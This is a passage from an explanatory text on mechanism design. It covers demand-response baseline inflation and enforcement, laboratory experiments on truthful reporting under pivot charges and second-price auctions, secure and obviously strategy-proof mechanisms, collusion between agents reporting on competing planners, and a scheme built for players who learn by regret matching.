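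The paper proves that reporting both figures truthfully is a dominant strategy, but only if customers do not know how the operator forms the groups. A customer who knew might overstate its value to join a group with higher pay. For customers who do know, an appendix gives a more complicated version that adjusts each customer's chance of being called.

### When customers do not know their own baseline

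The 2017 proof assumes that customers know exactly how much they will use and that an extra kWh is worth nothing to them. In the earlier example, an extra kWh was worth nearly its price, and a small overstatement is then cheap again. The 2019 paper by Muthirayan and colleagues drops both assumptions. It uses a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between stated and actual use, in either direction. The average overstatement is then

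(1/s + λ) × pr/(1 − p)

where p is the chance of a call and a smaller λ means a harsher penalty. In the earlier example, with a very harsh penalty and a call in one event in ten, the customer overstates its baseline by about 1.1 kWh. With a call in one event in fifty, the figure is 0.2 kWh. Truth is nearly the best report when calls are rare, because the customer would pay for its lie at almost every event and profit from it at very few.

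At one call in ten, the scheme does no better than a plain ten-day average for a single event, which the customer inflated by 1 kWh. It does better than averages that are adjusted for the day. The paper proves that customers inflate such an average by more than r/s, or 10 kWh in the example, but the proof leaves out California's 20% cap, which would limit the inflation from the adjustment to 4 kWh.

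Calling customers less often also means the operator must recruit more of them, since a 10% chance of being called requires ten groups. In the paper's simulations, where recruiting each customer costs $2, lowering the chance of a call saves the operator little more money once it reaches about 10% for large industrial customers and about 20% for shops and similar businesses.

Even honest customers will sometimes owe a penalty, because their use varies with the weather and with whether anyone is at home. To make joining safe, the operator can ignore gaps up to some allowance, but customers can then inflate their baselines by up to that much more. If the customer's use in the example varies by 3 kWh either way, the overstatement could reach 4.1 kWh, about as much as California's cap allows.

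Because the penalty applies during the event, the operator fines customers it did not call if they use less power than they predicted, even though power is short then.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

Operators still rely mainly on estimates. Besides averaging past use, they can fit a statistical model to it or compare customers with a similar group outside the programme. A control group takes a customer's own history out of the calculation, but it needs extra meters, and Muthirayan and colleagues argue that the usual adjustment for the day restores the incentive to inflate the estimate.

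PJM used to credit a fixed saving, based on historical data, to homes without interval meters, which record use over short periods. Companies that enroll these customers must now use current interval-meter readings from a representative sample instead, which PJM considers more accurate (FERC 2026). A household outside the sample cannot raise its own credit by wasting power, but someone still has to estimate what the sampled homes would have used otherwise. The rules remain in dispute. In September 2024, FERC rejected a complaint by Enerwise, now called CPower, that one of them was unjust, but a similar complaint was before FERC in 2026.

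FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) settled an investigation into whether Voltus had registered customers for demand response without their knowledge. No baseline formula can prevent this kind of deception, because the customer does not know that it has promised to use less power.

It is unclear how common baseline inflation is. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) uses case studies to illustrate how customers can gain by using too much power before an event. The 20% inflation that Muthirayan and colleagues attribute to California's method is likewise a prediction for customers who respond fully to the incentive, not a measurement. Enforcement cases prove that some companies did inflate their baselines, but the signs were conspicuous: a mill's purchases jumped by tens of megawatts at 7 am, and a ballpark turned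 on its lights when no game was being played. Inflation by a household is harder to detect, because running an air conditioner a little harder for ten days looks like a response to warm weather. FERC conceded in the Rumford case that "even rigorous measurement and verification programs may not stop deceptive conduct".

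## Laboratory subjects asked for their true values

Electricity customers inflate their baselines because they make money by doing so. Under pivot charges, a false report never leaves a person better off than a true one, whatever the others do, so in theory nobody has a reason to lie. Economists can test whether people actually tell the truth by assigning each subject a value in a laboratory, asking for a report of it, and paying real money according to the rules. The experimenters know the true values, so they can count the false reports.

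### How often people report truthfully

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, applied the pivot charge to a public project, as in the vote on the well. Only about 10% of the reports were truthful, according to Soyama and Mori's (2009) Japanese article, *The Truth-Inducing Performance of the Pivotal Mechanism under Adaptive Learning*. Attiyeh and colleagues found that the failure cost much more than they had expected, and left its cause unresolved. They did "not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

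Mori and Kawagoe (2001) gave a similar decision to subjects who knew only the rules, and 17% of their reports were truthful. When the subjects also had a table showing their payoff for every combination of reports, the share rose to nearly half.

In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) showed subjects the payoff table but not the rules, to give the scheme its best chance. Saijo and Yamato (2007) describe the design in the Japanese article *Secure Implementation*. The 80 subjects took part in Tokyo and at Purdue University in Indiana, and half of them faced pivot charges. The project was worth −6 to one member of each pair and 8 to the other, so the pair should have gone ahead. Each subject chose one of 25 numbers standing for possible reports and met a new partner in each of eight or ten rounds.

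Because of ties, each subject had two best numbers, the true value and the one just below it. Both members chose one of these in 90 of the 180 pairs, so between 50% and 75% of individuals were truthful. The project went ahead in 150 pairs, so one pair in six made the wrong decision.

The other 40 subjects chose the size of a project instead of voting for or against it, again with only a payoff table to guide them. Both members reported truthfully in 146 of 180 pairs.

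| Experiment | Decision | What subjects saw | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Yes or no | Rules | About 10% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Yes or no | Rules | 17% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Yes or no | Rules and payoff table | Nearly 50% |
| Cason and colleagues | Yes or no | Payoff table | 50% of pairs |
| Cason and colleagues | Size | Payoff table | 81% of pairs |

Even honest pairs lost money on the yes-or-no project. One member lost 6, and the other gained 8 but paid a charge of 6, so together they were 4 worse off than if they had never considered the project. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* compares pivot charges with a scheme in which members offer contributions. When subjects knew each other's payoffs, voluntary contributions produced a larger total surplus and did better at leaving nobody worse off.

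### Subjects who do not see that truth is best

The success of payoff tables suggests that many subjects do not understand the scheme. Kawagoe (2022), a Japanese overview of behavioural mechanism design, describes an experiment in which advice also helped. More bidders bid their true value when the experimenters told them in advance that this was a dominant strategy. The experiment used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is the pivot charge for a single item.

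Soyama and Mori describe an earlier experiment in which they allowed only three possible reports and replaced the other person with a computer that chose at random. This raised the truthful share to 64.1%. A fair number of the other subjects reported as if the pivot charge did not exist. Anyone who overlooks the charge and gains from the project will exaggerate as much as possible.

Mori and Kawagoe blame the scheme itself, because for any particular set of reports by the others, some lie does just as well as the truth. Subjects can see the advantage of honesty only by comparing all the combinations of reports, which the payoff table lets them do.

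### Mistakes that cost nothing

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 6. Every bid above 6 wins and earns 4, so a bidder who wrongly bids 15 gets the same result as one who bids 10 and learns nothing from the mistake.

Soyama and Mori tested whether this slows people down. Their subjects again faced a computer that reported 50, 70 or 90 at random, but each subject's true value stayed at 70 for 18 rounds so that they could learn from their results. In one version the project was a yes-or-no decision, and in the other the reports determined its size. Subjects did not see the payoffs in advance.

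| Subject's report | Yes or no: payoff if the computer reports 50 / 70 / 90 | Size: payoff if the computer reports 50 / 70 / 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / −9 / 9 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| 70 (true) | 0 / 9 / 9 | 100 / 200 / 100 |
| 90 | −2 / 9 / 9 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

In the yes-or-no version, a subject who always overstated lost 2 points in a third of the rounds and nothing in the others. When subjects chose the size, every false report cost 100 points. (The points were worth less money in that version.)

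In the first nine rounds, the share of truthful reports was similar in the two versions, at 49.2% for the yes-or-no project and 45.5% for the choice of size. In the last nine rounds, the shares were 57.8% and 85.9%. Subjects evidently learned from their payoffs rather than from the instructions, and they learned much faster when every lie lowered their payoff. By the sixteenth round, 82% of those choosing the size had begun reporting truthfully and never went back to lying, compared with 25% in the yes-or-no version.

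Soyama and Mori then replaced the subjects with simple computer programs. One program favoured reports that had most often earned the highest payoff so far and least often the lowest. Over 10,000 runs, it reported truthfully 86.1% of the time when choosing the size and 56.9% of the time in the yes-or-no version.

However, subjects do not always learn from costly mistakes. An earlier experiment by Kawagoe and Mori also let subjects choose the size, but in groups of five, with ten possible reports and ten rounds. Only 20% of the reports were truthful, and subjects hardly improved. Soyama and Mori think ten rounds were too few for so many possibilities.

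### Lies that fit together

Another weakness, which Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out, is that false reports can form an equilibrium. In the pivot sessions, suppose the member who would lose 6 reports −15 and the member who would gain 8 reports 0. The project does not go ahead. If either member alone switched to the truth, the total would still be negative. To get the project, the second member would have to claim at least 15, and would then pay 15 for something worth 8. Neither can gain by acting alone, so the project stays rejected even though it would give the pair a net gain of 2.

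Saijo and Yamato count 327 equilibria among the 625 possible pairs of reports, and 165 of them lead to the wrong decision. Subjects may even prefer some of these 165. In the example, nobody pays a charge, so the pair ends up 4 better off than if both had reported honestly.

Saijo and colleagues therefore propose a stricter goal, secure implementation. A scheme achieves it if truth is a dominant strategy that leads to the right outcome, and every other equilibrium leads to that outcome too. They prove that a rule can meet this goal if and only if truth is a dominant strategy and the rule has what they call the rectangular property. For two agents with true states θ₁ and θ₂, the property says:

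If agent 1 is indifferent between reporting θ₁ and r₁ when agent 2 reports r₂, and agent 2 is indifferent between reporting θ₂ and r₂ when agent 1 reports r₁, then the reports (r₁, r₂) must lead to the same outcome as (θ₁, θ₂).

The lies of −15 and 0 break this rule because each member is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, but the two lies together stop the project. Saijo and Yamato report that no scheme that always picks the best project is secure if the group chooses from a finite list of projects and members may value them in any way. The vote on the well therefore cannot be made secure.

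The size experiment was secure. Its two members had ideal sizes of 12 and 17, and each lost the square of the gap between their ideal and the chosen size. The planner chose the average of the two reported ideals and added a Groves transfer. If a member's true ideal is p, their report is r and the other member's report is s, the member's total loss is

½(r − p)² + ½(s − p)²

A lie therefore costs ½(r − p)² whatever the other member reports. Truth is the only best reply, so there is no other equilibrium. (In the experiment, rounding meant that neighbouring numbers sometimes paid the same, but truth was still the only equilibrium.)

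The higher truthful share in the size version fits this theory, but the details of the pivot sessions fit it less well. Only one of the 180 pairs reached an equilibrium with the wrong decision. Another 60 pairs reached false equilibria that still led to the right decision, and the other 29 wrong decisions came from pairs that were not in equilibrium.

Subjects also lose different amounts of money from mistakes in the two versions, so this experiment cannot separate that explanation from the one about equilibria. Soyama and Mori's experiment can, because its subjects played against a computer that reported at random, so they could not settle into an equilibrium with it. The gap between the two versions still appeared, which suggests that small losses from mistakes are enough to produce it.

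### Collusion and spite

Collusion cannot explain false reports to a computer. It is also unlikely to explain those in the pivot sessions, where subjects met a new partner every round and did not know that there were two types of player.

*The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) tests the mechanism under conditions more favorable to collusion. Its groups choose among several alternatives, some of which set one subgroup's interests against the other's. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and one subgroup has a simple way to collude, much as the two supporters in Green and Laffont's example do when they both exaggerate. The subjects showed little sign of colluding unless members of a subgroup could talk to each other.

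Bidders in second-price auctions usually bid above their true value, as Saijo (2004) notes in *Design Science*, and spite may be part of the reason. Kawagoe cites research suggesting that bidders who expect to lose raise their bids to make the winner pay more. This would explain why most errors are overbids, which the low cost of mistakes does not explain on its own.

### Auctions in which truth is obvious

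In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a test for whether people with limited reasoning can recognise a dominant strategy. A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever another strategy first departs from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying. A scheme is obviously strategy-proof if telling the truth is obviously dominant for everyone.

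Kawagoe shows why the second-price auction fails the test. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 dollars and considers bidding 11. The best outcome of bidding 11 is winning at a low price, such as 8 dollars, and gaining 2, while the worst outcome of bidding 10 is losing and gaining nothing. To see that 10 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, one case at a time.

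An ascending auction passes this test. The price rises until only one bidder is left, and an honest bidder who values the item at 10 stays in until the price reaches 10. At a price of 8, leaving gives a gain of 0, and staying in while planning to leave at 10 can't do worse. At a price of 10, staying in can't give a gain above 0. The bidder never has to think about what the others might do. The fixed fee of 60 for the machine also passes, since group A only has to compare 60 with what the machine is worth to it.

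The two auctions sell the item to the same person at essentially the same price if everyone plays their dominant strategy. In Li's experiments, however, subjects came closer to playing that strategy in the ascending auction.

*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) compared four rationing schemes based on a rule under which reporting one's true preference is a dominant strategy. An obviously strategy-proof scheme did no better than simply asking for reports. A scheme in which subjects reported one after another did slightly better, even though it has no dominant strategies. Giving subjects feedback while they could still change their reports improved results the most.

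This fits the evidence that people learn from results. In real use, however, such feedback would depend on the other agents' reports, so the planner would reveal something about those reports, which could help colluders.

Some goals also rule out obviously strategy-proof schemes. Matching schemes pair members of two groups, such as women and men in the textbook example, without using money. A matching is stable if no woman and man would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that no scheme that always produces stable matchings is obviously strategy-proof in general. In the best-known stable scheme, telling the truth is a dominant strategy for the side that makes the proposals, but according to Kawagoe the share of truthful reports in experiments ranges from 40% to 80%.

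### Reports about a competing planner

In the experiments so far, subjects who lied gained nothing. *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents* (Han and Leal, 2024) studies a case in which two agents can gain by lying together. In the experiment, two planners make payment offers to the same two agents. Neither planner sees the other's final offer, so each asks both agents whether the other has departed from its announced offer, much as a shop that promises to match its competitors' prices relies on customers to report those prices.

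- If both agents say no, the planner pays according to its normal schedule.
- If both say yes, it switches to a second schedule, designed to punish the rival.
- If they disagree, it pays nothing.

When the second schedule pays the agents more, both gain by falsely saying yes. Truth-telling is not a dominant strategy, because an agent who expects the other to lie does better by telling the same lie than by telling the truth and receiving nothing.

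Both agents told the truth in 67.3% of the pairs of reports, and 29.4% of the agents never lied. But agents learned over time whether their partner was willing to lie. After allowing for incentives and differences between groups, Han and Leal estimate that the average probability of a joint lie rose from about 9% at the start to just under 20% at the end. It came close to 40% for many groups and stayed below 5% for some.

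Agents in groups that managed at least one joint lie earned about 8% less than agents in groups that never did. Coordinating on a lie is difficult, and a failed attempt leaves both agents with nothing.

### A scheme for players who learn by trial

If people find good reports by trial and error, a planner can design the scheme around that process. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, assume that players use a simple rule called regret matching. After each round, a player calculates, for each other message, how much more it would have earned on average by always sending that message. It then sends each message with a probability proportional to that gain, leaving out messages that would have earned less.

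If everyone follows such a rule, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint behaviour in which no player, knowing its own message, would gain by switching. Banerjee and colleagues construct transfers under which every correlated equilibrium gives the outcome the planner wants.

The scheme relies on agents exposing one another's lies. In the simulation, an object is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 8, and the planner wants them to trade at 10. If the seller's cost were only 2, the price would be 6, so the buyer might falsely report a cost of 2 to get the lower price.

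1. At a price of 6, the seller would lose 2. The seller can challenge the report and sell half as much for 3 instead, which loses only 1.
2. If the seller's cost really were 2, selling at 6 would earn 4 and a challenge would earn only 2. The seller therefore challenges false reports and leaves true ones alone.
3. A buyer whose report the seller challenges pays a fine larger than anything the buyer could gain from the trade.

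In equilibrium nobody lies or challenges, so nobody pays a fine. The simulated buyer and seller settled on truthful reports after about 200 rounds. Under two earlier schemes, players using the same learning rule took about 2,500 and 5,000 rounds and paid much more in transfers before settling.

Two hundred rounds is still a lot for people. Saijo discusses an older scheme for public goods that reached equilibrium only after the same subjects had repeated it several hundred times, and argues that a scheme that needs even 100 repetitions has hardly any practical use. The values in the simulation also stay fixed, whereas a real buyer and seller may trade only once.

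The scheme also solves an easier problem than the earlier cases pose, because Banerjee and colleagues assume that the agents know one another's states and only the planner does not. The seller can expose the buyer's lie because it is about the seller's own cost. In the vote on the well, only Cora knows what the well is worth to her, so nobody else could challenge her report.
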